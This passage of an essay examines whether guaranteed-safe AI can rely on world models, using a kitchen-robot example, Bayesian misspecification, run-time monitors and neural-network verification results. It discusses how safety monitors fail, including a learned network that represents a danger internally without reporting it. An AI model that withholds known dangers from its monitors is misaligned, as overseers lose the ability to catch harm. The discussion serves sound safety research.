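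One of their tests resembles the kitchen's slick floor. In a slippery zone, a simulated car travelled 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. A rival filter relied on disagreement among several networks to detect unfamiliar situations, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions, so the filter didn't react and the car crashed. The adaptive filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away. A network trained to represent uncertainty can likewise be confident and wrong if none of the theories it learned from included the slippery zone.

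The experiments also included 480 runs in which a real robot arm replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative.

The theorem behind the filter is much weaker than these results. With the settings used on the real arm, it allows the model's error to exceed the ball's radius on up to 56 per cent of the 150 steps in a ten-second run. This limit holds with a probability of only 75 per cent, and it assumes that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption, and that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. The filter can also react only after an error has occurred, which is too late if the first error comes when the pan tips over.

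*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proposes a method for planners that influence the people around them. It updates the policy in rounds, using an adversarially robust form of conformal prediction. Any such approach has to account for how each new policy can change people's behaviour again.

### Harms too rare to calibrate

Conformal prediction works well for quantities that engineers can measure on every run, such as the child's position. It does little to check a predicted injury probability of 0.000004, because engineers can observe whether the child got burned on a crossing but not how likely a burn was. Almost every crossing also ends without a burn, so there are few injuries to compare with the prediction.

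The 3/N rule for sampled theories also applies to real trials, so a limit of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 crossings without a burn. A single burn would raise the requirement to about 474,000. One robot making 50 crossings a day would need more than 16 years to complete 300,000. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish in six days, but they would carry boiling water past children 300,000 times before anyone knew whether it was safe. Any significant change to the robot's software could require starting the trials again.

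Running the trials in a simulator avoids the danger, but then the bound applies only to the simulator. Recording near misses gives more data from real kitchens, but someone has to establish how often burns occur relative to near misses.

Engineers usually arrive at very low risk estimates by combining measurements of separate parts, as in the earlier fault tree for the robot's camera and laser scanner. About 3,000 successful trials of each sensor can support a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each. If the sensors fail independently, the combined miss rate is below one in a million, which would take about three million trials to show directly. But 3,000 crossings in a kitchen without steam wouldn't reveal that steam can make both sensors fail together.

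## The case that accuracy, not form, is the obstacle

Sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI think the main difficulty is matching the model to the world, whatever form the model takes. If nobody thinks of steam and no data include it, an audited set of equations, a learned posterior and a calibrated network will all leave it out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe in a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers list what could go wrong and argue about each threat directly.

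One reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann (2025) adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it isn't clear guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones. This is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, since a list of threats is also a model of the world, though an informal one, but it doesn't make the assumptions accurate.

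### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of error per step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in 1,000, a guarantee over 1,000 steps has a probability of only about 37 per cent. Raising that figure to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Keeping the total chance of model error below the kitchen robot's limit of one in 100,000 requires an ε of about one in 100 million. Under the 3/N rule, demonstrating that directly would take about 300 million independent steps without a mismatch.

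The formula assumes that if the model has been right so far, its chance of error at the next step is at most ε. If we know only that the overall chance of error at each step is 0.001, every run of 1,000 steps might contain exactly one error, and the chance of an error-free run would be zero. At the other extreme, the model might be either right throughout a run or wrong throughout, and the chance of an error-free run would be 99.9 per cent. Many real errors are probably closer to the second case. For example, a model that omits steam will be wrong all evening in every robot that uses it.

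The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong model doesn't always cause an accident. But it contains no term for the model's form, so a readable or Bayesian form can help only by making errors rarer or easier to notice in time.

### Mars landers, viruses and cautious models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the most detailed case against expecting accurate models. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. An analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

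Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell's life. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. It would also require measuring the body's starting state. In 2024, Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

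Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need this precision. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if the model doesn't give the exact temperature or include every initial condition. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and blocking any sequence that might let a virus enter a cell. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because the check is cautious, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

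Ammann's reply is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body. But a cautious model is sound only if it covers every route to harm, and Dickson had already named another route, which is inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Ammann's check could be entirely right about how viruses enter cells and still pass a sequence that is dangerous when inserted this way. Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, offers a simpler solution for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The proof would then need no biology, but safety would still depend on the board approving only safe sequences.

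Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that a safety specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is to quantify risk. That reading of the 2024 definition is correct, but a bound of one in 100,000 depends on the model's accuracy just as much as a bound of zero does.

A cautious model also has to be informative enough for people to approve some actions. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that writes software. Before anyone could run its code, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a "zero-day", a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Otherwise people would have to reject all of the code. Greenblatt thinks making this distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the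 AI has, and that people are very unlikely to get a readable model that capable, even with vast amounts of AI labour.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, replies that the world model has to predict only the variables in the specification. Engineers don't need to model the climate to prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude. Greenblatt answers that those few variables may depend on almost anything else. A program that predicted only scientific papers, and only in lower case, would be about as hard to build as one that predicted all text.

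Who is right depends on how much of the world the model can leave out for a given specification. To check that "the AI never sends data outside this channel", it can leave out most of the world. To check that "the child doesn't get burned", it has to include almost everything, because even a doorbell or a quarrel with a sibling might send the child running. Such causes can be left out only if a limit such as the child's top speed makes it irrelevant why the child runs.

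Ammann accepts restrictions of this kind, and recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electricity grids, not for chatbots or problems that depend on what one person decides to do. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates fall back on such closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the need for guarantees on current and near-future AI when they argue that the work is important. Ammann's best response is that verified software and infrastructure would give a rogue AI fewer weaknesses to exploit. That is a good reason to fund the work, but securing software and infrastructure is a narrower aim than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

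### Whether a Bayesian model knows its own ignorance

A learned Bayesian predictor could avoid some of this modelling work, and its defenders expect it to be uncertain where it lacks knowledge. Skalse gives the example of an agent that was trained to collect coins but learned to go to the right instead, which fitted its training equally well. A learner that kept both patterns would give a warning when they disagreed. But CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* notes that measuring uncertainty defeats its purpose if the model sometimes signals none just before it fails.

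Greenblatt asks why a posterior would give this warning if an ensemble doesn't. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. If the prior covers neural networks, the posterior will include many networks that learned the same false pattern. If another prior is better, developers could build it into ordinary training.

Skalse concedes that small ensembles don't help much in practice, and that with a prior over networks, exact Bayesian learning should in the limit resemble a very large ensemble. Skalse still thinks a Bayesian method might need less computation, be easier to prove things about, handle very unlikely events better, or have a prior that people can read. Greenblatt sees value only in the readable prior, and doesn't think having one requires Bayesian methods.

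The number of theories matters more than Greenblatt allows. Suppose the theory that the robot's gripper is failing has a posterior of 2 per cent. Five independent draws from the posterior have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while the exact posterior always includes it. Greenblatt also asks how an AI that had to be cautious about a million models could ever do anything. Skalse answers that no particular floor plan is likely for a building chosen at random, but we can be nearly certain that the building has a door. Similarly, a million theories of the kitchen could differ in most of their predictions and still all predict that the pan will stay upright. But if a few plausible theories predict otherwise, a strict verifier will stop the robot.

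But Bayesian averaging can preserve a minority prediction only if some theory already makes it. If every theory assumes dry tiles, the posterior's predictions about a steamy kitchen may be as confidently wrong as the ensemble's were in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

Some supporters accept much of this. Matt MacDermott, introducing the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, expects readers to object that getting a Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and he agrees.

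### What a posterior does when every theory is wrong

The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories generated the data. Statisticians have studied what happens otherwise. Let p(y) be the real probability of an observation y. The *relative entropy* of a theory τ, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its predictions are from reality:

K(τ) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / P(y | τ) )

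For n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

(1/n) · log( P(τ₁ | D) / P(τ₂ | D) ) → K(τ₂) − K(τ₁)

The contribution of the priors shrinks toward zero as n grows because it is divided by n. The remaining term is an average over the observations, which converges to its expected value. With a finite list of theories, the posterior therefore concentrates on whichever has the smallest relative entropy, even if none is true. Robert Berk proved a more general version of this result in 1966.

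The nearest theory by this measure can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the robot records whether each crossing is slow and whether it slips, and the two are independent.

| | Chance of a slow crossing | Chance of a slip | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real kitchen | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0201 |
| Theory B | 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.0036 |

Theory A is exactly right about slips but slightly wrong about speed, while Theory B is right about speed but makes slips 100 times too rare. After 10,000 crossings with ten slips, the slip record favours A by a factor of roughly 10¹⁶, but the speed data from all the crossings favour B by roughly 10⁸⁷. Unless the prior favoured A extremely strongly, the posterior is now almost entirely on B, and more data will move it further towards B. The cautious rule from 2024 doesn't help, because at any workable α it would have dropped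 A long ago.

Fitting the theories to slips alone would reverse the result, which supports Skalse's view that a world model should concentrate on what the specification mentions. Separate equations for speed and slips would also help, because the posterior could then combine B's speed equation with A's slip equation. So form has some effect on accuracy. However, somebody has to choose the right separation, and there will always be far fewer slips than ordinary crossings to learn from.

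When the family of theories is very large, the posterior may not even settle on the one nearest the truth. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017) by fitting standard linear models to simulated data. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but only some of the data points were noisy. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms.

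Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause *hypercompression*. A mixture of bad models can imitate uneven noise and so predict the data better than any single model in the family. Under Bayes' rule, a group of theories can gain weight because its average predicts well, even though each member is far from the truth. This is a problem for a verifier that draws theories from a neural sampler and checks them one at a time. Even a perfect sampler would mostly draw bad theories, and good average predictions could hide this.

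Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)^η

A smaller η makes the posterior respond less to each observation, and their method for choosing η from the data gave encouraging results. But a smaller η wouldn't fix the kitchen model. With η = 0.1 and equal priors, theory B would still be favored by about 15 million to one after the same 10,000 crossings, because lowering η doesn't change which theory is nearest.

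### Noticing that the model is wrong

If errors are unavoidable, engineers can try to catch them during operation. A *run-time monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler, safer policy when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the need for a monitor does show that the proof alone isn't enough.

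A monitor can improve the earlier figure considerably. If it catches a share c of the model's errors in time, the chance of avoiding an uncaught error over n steps is at least

(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, catching 90 per cent of errors raises the figure from 37 to about 90 per cent, and catching 99 per cent raises it to about 99. But the monitor must catch those errors before they cause harm. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot whose developers modelled its soft rubber bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when they stop matching the real bat. That robot would only lose points by missing a few balls, whereas the kitchen robot's first error may cause the accident.

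Ammann also describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which is meant to switch controllers before harm occurs. An advanced controller carries the pan, and a simple one can only set it down and wait. The verifier checks whether the simple controller would still be able to make the situation safe about two steps from now. If not, the system switches to the simple controller immediately. This is Ammann's main answer to the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who objects that safety in an open world can't be proved because the proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. The architecture needs only short proofs and no complete definition of safety. But the world model still determines which situations count as recoverable. If the model leaves out the possibility of a jammed gripper, the robot may be unable to put the pan down when it has to.

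Errors are easier to trace to a particular assumption in an explicit model than in a learned one. If an explicit model assumes that the child never moves faster than three metres a second, one measurement of 3.4 metres a second refutes that assumption, even if the pan is across the room at the time, and engineers know what to change. A learned predictor gives each observation a probability q, so a monitor can add up −log q and raise an alarm when the total is much higher than expected, but the alarm doesn't identify the faulty assumption.

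An alarm may be enough to stop the system, though. Skalse suggests training a black-box network on the rules of chess, verifying a chess-playing AI against it, and stopping play if the network ever makes a wrong prediction. This is a good argument that a model can be monitored without being readable, but chess is a favourable case because the whole board is visible and errors show up at once.

In a kitchen, the total can hide the errors that matter. Under theory B, two slips in 2,000 crossings have a probability of about one in 5,000, so a monitor that counts slips would raise an alarm. If the network also predicts thousands of other quantities, such as the pixels of a camera image, the same two slips might go unnoticed in the ordinary variation of the total. Engineers can monitor slips separately, but only if they know in advance that slips are important, which is some of the knowledge that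 an explicit model requires.

Continued learning can also hide the warning that large prediction errors would give. As the predictor shifts weight towards the nearest available theory, its overall errors shrink, even if that theory still greatly underestimates how often slips happen.

Monitoring fails altogether when the sensor readings match the model's predictions and both are wrong. Greenblatt worries less about confused networks than about ones that represent a danger internally without reporting it. Getting such a network to report the danger is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the child, and the network correctly predicts that the camera will show an empty floor. The monitor finds no discrepancy, although the child is standing next to the pan. An explicit model can have separate variables for where the child is and what the camera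 shows, so a reviewer can ask when they might differ. A learned network may contain the same distinction, but the monitor can't use it unless someone can find it in the network or train the network to report it.

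## What a formal verifier needs, and whether a neural model can supply it

A monitor compares a world model with events as they happen, but a verifier must bound the risk before the robot moves. Whether this requires an explicit model is largely a technical question. A four-state model is enough to show what verification tools use in their calculations.

### A pan with four states

Suppose the robot's pan is steady, wobbling, spilled or delivered in any second. The table gives the probability of each state one second later. A spilled or delivered pan stays as it is.

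| Now | Steady | Wobbling | Spilled | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wobbling | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Let s be the chance that a steady pan ever spills, and w the same chance for a wobbling pan. Then

s = 0.89s + 0.01w
w = 0.90s + 0.10

The solution is s = 1/101, or about 0.99 per cent, and w = 11/101, or about 10.9 per cent.

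The calculation depends on a defined set of states and a rule for moving between them. If a pan that had been wobbling for three seconds were more likely to spill than one that had just started, the table wouldn't determine the answer unless the state included how long the pan had been wobbling.

A real pan can also tilt by any amount. If "steady" covers every tilt from 0 to 2 degrees and the chance of a wobble depends on the tilt, the 0.01 in the table must be the highest chance for any tilt in that range. The verifier can't check infinitely many tilts one by one, so it needs a way to bound the rule over a whole set of states at once. If the highest chance of a wobble is p, and the chance of delivery stays at 0.10, the spill risk is at most p/(1 + p). Using a bound on p that is twice the true value nearly doubles the bound on spill risk.

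Large models also have to be built from parts. A spill burns the child only if the child is within reach, so a verifier can combine the pan's chain with a model of the child and track pairs of states, such as "wobbling, child near". The risk of a burn is about 0.2 per cent if the child is near a fifth of the time, whatever the pan is doing, but about 1 per cent if the child comes running whenever the pan wobbles. The combined model therefore has to specify whether the child's position depends on what the pan is doing.

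A specification can be one of the parts. One example is the rule that the pan must not wobble twice in one crossing. The chain keeps no record of earlier wobbles, so the verifier pairs it with a counter. A steady pan wobbles before delivery with probability 1/11, recovers with probability 0.9, and wobbles again with probability 1/11, so the probability of breaking the rule is about 0.74 per cent.

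Finally, a verifier benefits from a certificate that is easy to check. Give a steady pan a score of 0.01, a wobbling one 0.11, a spilled one 1 and a delivered one 0. From "steady", the average score a second later is 0.89 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.01. From "wobbling", it is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.109. The score is never negative and never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 1, the score for a spill. Checking the certificate took two sums, however long it took to find, and the same check can work for models with infinitely many states, where nobody could solve the equations.

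A neural network could supply the transition rule, provided that a tool can bound the network's outputs. A person doesn't need to be able to read the model for a formal verifier to use it.

### Pushing intervals through a network

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so "the output is below 0.01 for every tilt from 0 to 2 degrees" is a definite mathematical statement. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, such a network is a linear formula. A verifier could in principle check every combination and get an exact answer, but 50 units have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical tools compute bounds on the output instead, which takes less computation.

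The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. Suppose a network with two ReLU units returns the chance of a wobble, in per cent, for a tilt of x degrees:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
output = a − b

The output rises to 1 per cent at a tilt of one degree and stays there. To bound it for all tilts from 0 to 2 degrees, the method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Unit a lies between 0 and 2, and unit b between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

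The upper limit of 2 per cent is sound, but it is twice the true maximum of 1 per cent, and it raises the bound on spills from 1/101 to 1/51. The limit is too high because the method combined a = 2, which occurs only at a tilt of two degrees, with b = 0, which occurs only at one degree or less.

Splitting the range into pieces d degrees wide lowers the bound to 1 + d per cent, so ten pieces bring it down to 1.2 per cent. But at ten pieces per input, a network with four inputs would need 10,000 boxes, and one with twenty inputs would need 10²⁰.

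Better tools track how the units depend on the input. For tilts between 1 and 2 degrees, a equals x and b equals x − 1, so their difference is exactly 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear formulas of this kind with repeated splitting and runs on graphics processors.

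### Networks as certificates

Researchers also use networks as certificates. For a pan that can tilt at any angle, the four scores become a function of the angle, which a network can represent. Engineers train the network on sampled movements until the score it assigns does not rise, on average, after a movement. They then use a solver or interval bounds to check this condition for every state. If the check finds a state where the condition fails, they can add that state to the training data, then train and check again.

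A neural network can fit a complicated risk more closely than simpler formulas. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) compares linear and neural supermartingales on a short program whose true risk of failure rises in steps. A certificate must stay above those steps, so a straight line leaves large gaps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that move continuously and randomly, such as a pendulum balanced on its end, and checks the certificates with interval bound propagation.

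*Barrier functions* are a related kind of certificate, often used when movement isn't random. One example is the robot's stopping distance minus its distance from the child. If this number starts below zero, and no permitted movement can take it above zero, the robot can always stop in time.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that, because of approximation errors, a learned certificate carries no guarantee until somebody verifies it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports on an unverified learned barrier function that was supposed to override a simulated vehicle's controller whenever the controller's commands looked unsafe. Only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

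The most impressive results for neural certificates come from computer hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) try to prove properties such as "this memory buffer will always fill up again". They pair the circuit with a small machine that recognizes violations, much as we paired the pan with a counter. Their certificate is a score that falls whenever the circuit takes another step towards violating the property. In their example, the score starts at 14 and drops by one each clock tick until the buffer is full. A whole-number score with a lower limit can't fall for ever, so the buffer must fill.

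The networks had two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 units. With a limit of five hours per task, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 for the best academic one. Training usually took less than five minutes. On 97 per cent of tasks, the solver's check took longer than the training. The method failed on all ten versions of one display circuit because training got stuck.

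ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped fund this work, which fits the programme's plan well because the network supplies the proof while the world model remains an explicit description of the circuit. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) likewise describes solver queries that use full knowledge of the model. A good neural certificate is therefore not evidence that a neural world model would be adequate.

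One task in the 2026 competition comes closer. A network with one hidden layer has learned how a simplified drone moves, and the tools must prove that a neural controller keeps the drone stable under this learned model. The whole problem has 275 parameters.

### A controller checked against a learned posterior

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of a Bayesian world model. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, so each possible set of weights acts as one theory of how the world works. The network in the paper learned how a simulated object moves when a controller pushes it across a plane. Two numbers describe the object's position and two describe its velocity. The network has one hidden layer of 50 units, and a Markov chain Monte Carlo method approximates its posterior.

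They wanted a lower bound on the probability that the object reaches a goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle. The calculation works backwards:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells. At the last step, a cell has a success probability of 1 if it lies in the goal and 0 otherwise.
2. Move back one step. For each cell, draw sets of weights from the posterior and widen each one into a small box of similar weights.
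3. Use interval bounds to find everywhere the object could go from any point in the cell, under any weights in the box, allowing for noise.
4. If every destination has a success probability of at least v, accept the box. The total posterior probability of the accepted boxes, multiplied by v and an allowance for extreme noise, is a lower bound for the cell.
5. Repeat until the first step.

Certifying a controller took about six hours on 90 processor cores. Wicker and colleagues also used the method to choose actions with the highest provable chance of success, which took about eight hours. The table compares the resulting controllers with ones trained in the usual way, with bounds averaged over all cells.

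| Obstacles | Controller | Success in simulation | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout | Ordinary | 79% | 21% |
| First layout | Chosen for provability | 94% | 79% |
| Second layout | Ordinary | 81% | 19% |
| Second layout | Chosen for provability | 94% | 60% |
| Zigzag | Ordinary | 82% | 19% |
| Zigzag | Chosen for provability | 100% | 71% |

So a verifier can compute sound bounds from a learned Bayesian model, and the bounds are much better when the controller is designed for verification. They are still far from meeting the kitchen's limit, since a proven success rate of 79 per cent allows a failure rate of up to 21 per cent.

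Computing time also grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable has 50 cells, adding two variables to describe the child would multiply the work by 2,500, turning six hours into about 20 months. Deeper networks also loosen the bounds. With 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 81 per cent for one layer to 62 per cent for three. Drawing more weights raised the three-layer figure to 87 per cent but took one and a half times as long.

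The bounds hold only for the approximate posterior used to calculate them, and a worse approximation can look safer. On the first layout, Wicker and colleagues also tried variational inference, a faster method that tends to underestimate uncertainty. For an ordinary controller, the average bound was 40 per cent with variational inference and 21 per cent with the Monte Carlo method, so the higher guarantee came from the posterior that probably understated the network's uncertainty.

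Their model also draws new weights at every step, which is common practice but differs from exact Bayesian prediction. In the earlier kitchen example, the floor had a 1.2 per cent chance of being slick, and the average chance of a slip was 0.34 per cent. Suppose an accident takes two slips in a row. If the model picks a new floor before each step, the probability of an accident is 0.34 per cent squared, or roughly one in 90,000. But a slick floor stays slick, and the chance of slipping twice on it is one in 25. The correct overall probability is about one in 2,100, more than 40 times as high. A verifier could do all its arithmetic correctly and still prove the lower, incorrect figure.

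### Learned models of a camera

Some researchers write explicit equations for how a vehicle moves and use a neural network only for what nobody can write equations for, such as what its camera will see. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using 128-pixel grey images.

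An image has too many pixels to divide the range of each one into cells, so Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can handle.

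They divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle for each. An aircraft that starts almost anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error is certain to stay on it. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it is near the centre within 16 seconds. These results hold for every image the generator can produce, but the camera might take images that the generator can't produce. One generator they tried drew only the gaps between the dashes on the centre line, so a proof based on it would have covered a runway without dashes. To catch such failures, they measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce.

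The main test in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car's possible distances and speeds are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells, and an earlier method had reached no conclusion for 3,868 of them. For a generator that produces grey images, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

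They also built a new kind of generator for colour images. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions, such as lighting, rather than arbitrary numbers. Each input has a stated range, so it is clear which conditions the guarantee covers. With this generator, they settled 82 per cent of the cells in 550 hours and hadn't yet analysed most of the rest.

The new generator has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the older one, and it reproduced unseen images better. In this case, the model that was easier to verify was also more accurate. But the images are only 32 pixels wide and come from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally ties the generator to a real camera.

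Both tests are good evidence that a verifier can use a learned model. To make the model usable, engineers had to give it a few inputs with known ranges and surround it with explicit equations of motion. In the later test, they also gave its remaining inputs a physical meaning.

### Present size limits

Ladner and colleagues list the networks used to test 13 verification programs in the 2026 competition. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The questions about it are narrow, such as whether slight changes to certain pixels can change the label. The networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and cover two to six state variables.

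Language models are transformers, and one set of competition tasks is designed to test the tools on transformers. Its two image classifiers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, and their designers simplified them for verification. Another set, which includes image generators that use transformers, has networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The organizers set these tasks, and the tools may not have solved all of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for both sets the year before. FAIR's Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, is about 420,000 times as large as the bigger classifier and 470 times as large as the biggest network in the generator set.

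Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the operation that lets each part of the input influence the others. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle. In about ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with a network that doesn't use attention, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. The largest network was the hardest to verify in this case, although its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate as the others'.

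Even modest networks can be too hard for the best tools. In a test that led to one competition task, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of the questions overall and on 14 per cent for the hardest network.

Very small probabilities are also hard to verify because computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. The competition's rules don't penalize a tool for a claimed violation if the network's output misses the required value by up to 0.0001. That tolerance is reasonable for image labels, but if the output were an injury probability, it would be ten times the kitchen's limit.

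These limits will probably loosen. Two researchers built vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, in two months, with Anthropic's Claude writing most of the code. But faster tools would still need something definite to verify.

### What a language-based predictor leaves out

The Scientist AI's Predictor answers questions in words. It has no stated transition rule and nothing like a table of states that a verification tool could follow from one second to the next.

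A verifier could instead query the network for the table's entries, such as the probability that a wobbling pan spills within a second, and use the four-state table to calculate a risk of 0.99 per cent. That calculation would be legitimate, but the table would be an explicit model written by engineers. They would have chosen the four states and assumed that earlier wobbles don't matter, and the network would only have supplied the probabilities.

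The Predictor's answers also may not form one consistent distribution. Suppose the verifier queries the Predictor directly for the probability that the pan spills on this crossing, and it returns 0.4 per cent. The table implies 0.99 per cent, so the model has no single spill probability for a tool to bound. Taking the higher figure is cautious, but another query for the same probability might return 3 per cent. The Markov chain can't give conflicting answers, because its table determines every other probability.

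A verifier also needs its questions to have a precise meaning. In the taxiing test, "off the runway" means more than 10 metres from the centre line, and that distance is a variable in the equations of motion. For a language-based predictor, only training connects the word "spill" with spilled pans. A tool might prove that the network returns less than 1 per cent for a particular sentence, but this would only establish how the network responds to those words, not how likely a spill is.

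One task that Ladner and colleagues describe shows how researchers currently handle this. They want to prove that a filter recognizes certain kinds of message to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is a robot, however people word them. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use a verification tool to try to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the filter, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model. A rewording that nobody tried may also fall outside the box.

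*ProbGuard* (2025) represents the behaviour of a language-model agent as a Markov chain and does not verify the language model itself. Each state of the chain records whether chosen conditions hold, such as "holding the pan" and "child within a metre" for a kitchen robot. Domain experts' knowledge informs the choice of conditions. While the agent is running, a tool can then calculate the chance of reaching a bad state, as we did for the pan. This gives a definite number, but its accuracy depends on the chosen conditions and the estimated probabilities.

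To compute a sound bound, a verifier needs defined states, a transition rule and a practical way to bound that rule over sets of states. A world model must therefore be explicit enough to supply these, but making it readable to people is a preference. A small learned model of how something moves can supply all three, and its bounds can reach Level 9 on the 2024 scale for verifiers, even if nobody can read its weights. A general predictor that answers questions in words can't yet supply them. Engineers can query it at run time, compare its answers with each other, and use past outcomes to estimate its errors, but these methods give an estimate or a statistical guarantee rather than a sound bound.

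The two kinds of model can be combined. A general predictor could propose ranges for the entries in a small table, and a verifier could compute a sound bound from the table. Any errors in the ranges would carry over into the proof. If the predictor puts the chance of a wobble at no more than 2 per cent and the true figure is 5, the verifier will prove that the pan spills on at most 1.96 per cent of crossings, when it spills on 4.76 per cent.

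## Whether neural predictors match the posterior and hold a coherent model

A verifier that uses a neural predictor's probabilities also inherits the predictor's errors. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that their Predictor converges to the exact posterior, but a real network never fully reaches it. Experiments can measure the gap, at least in problems simple enough to check.

### Checking an approximate posterior

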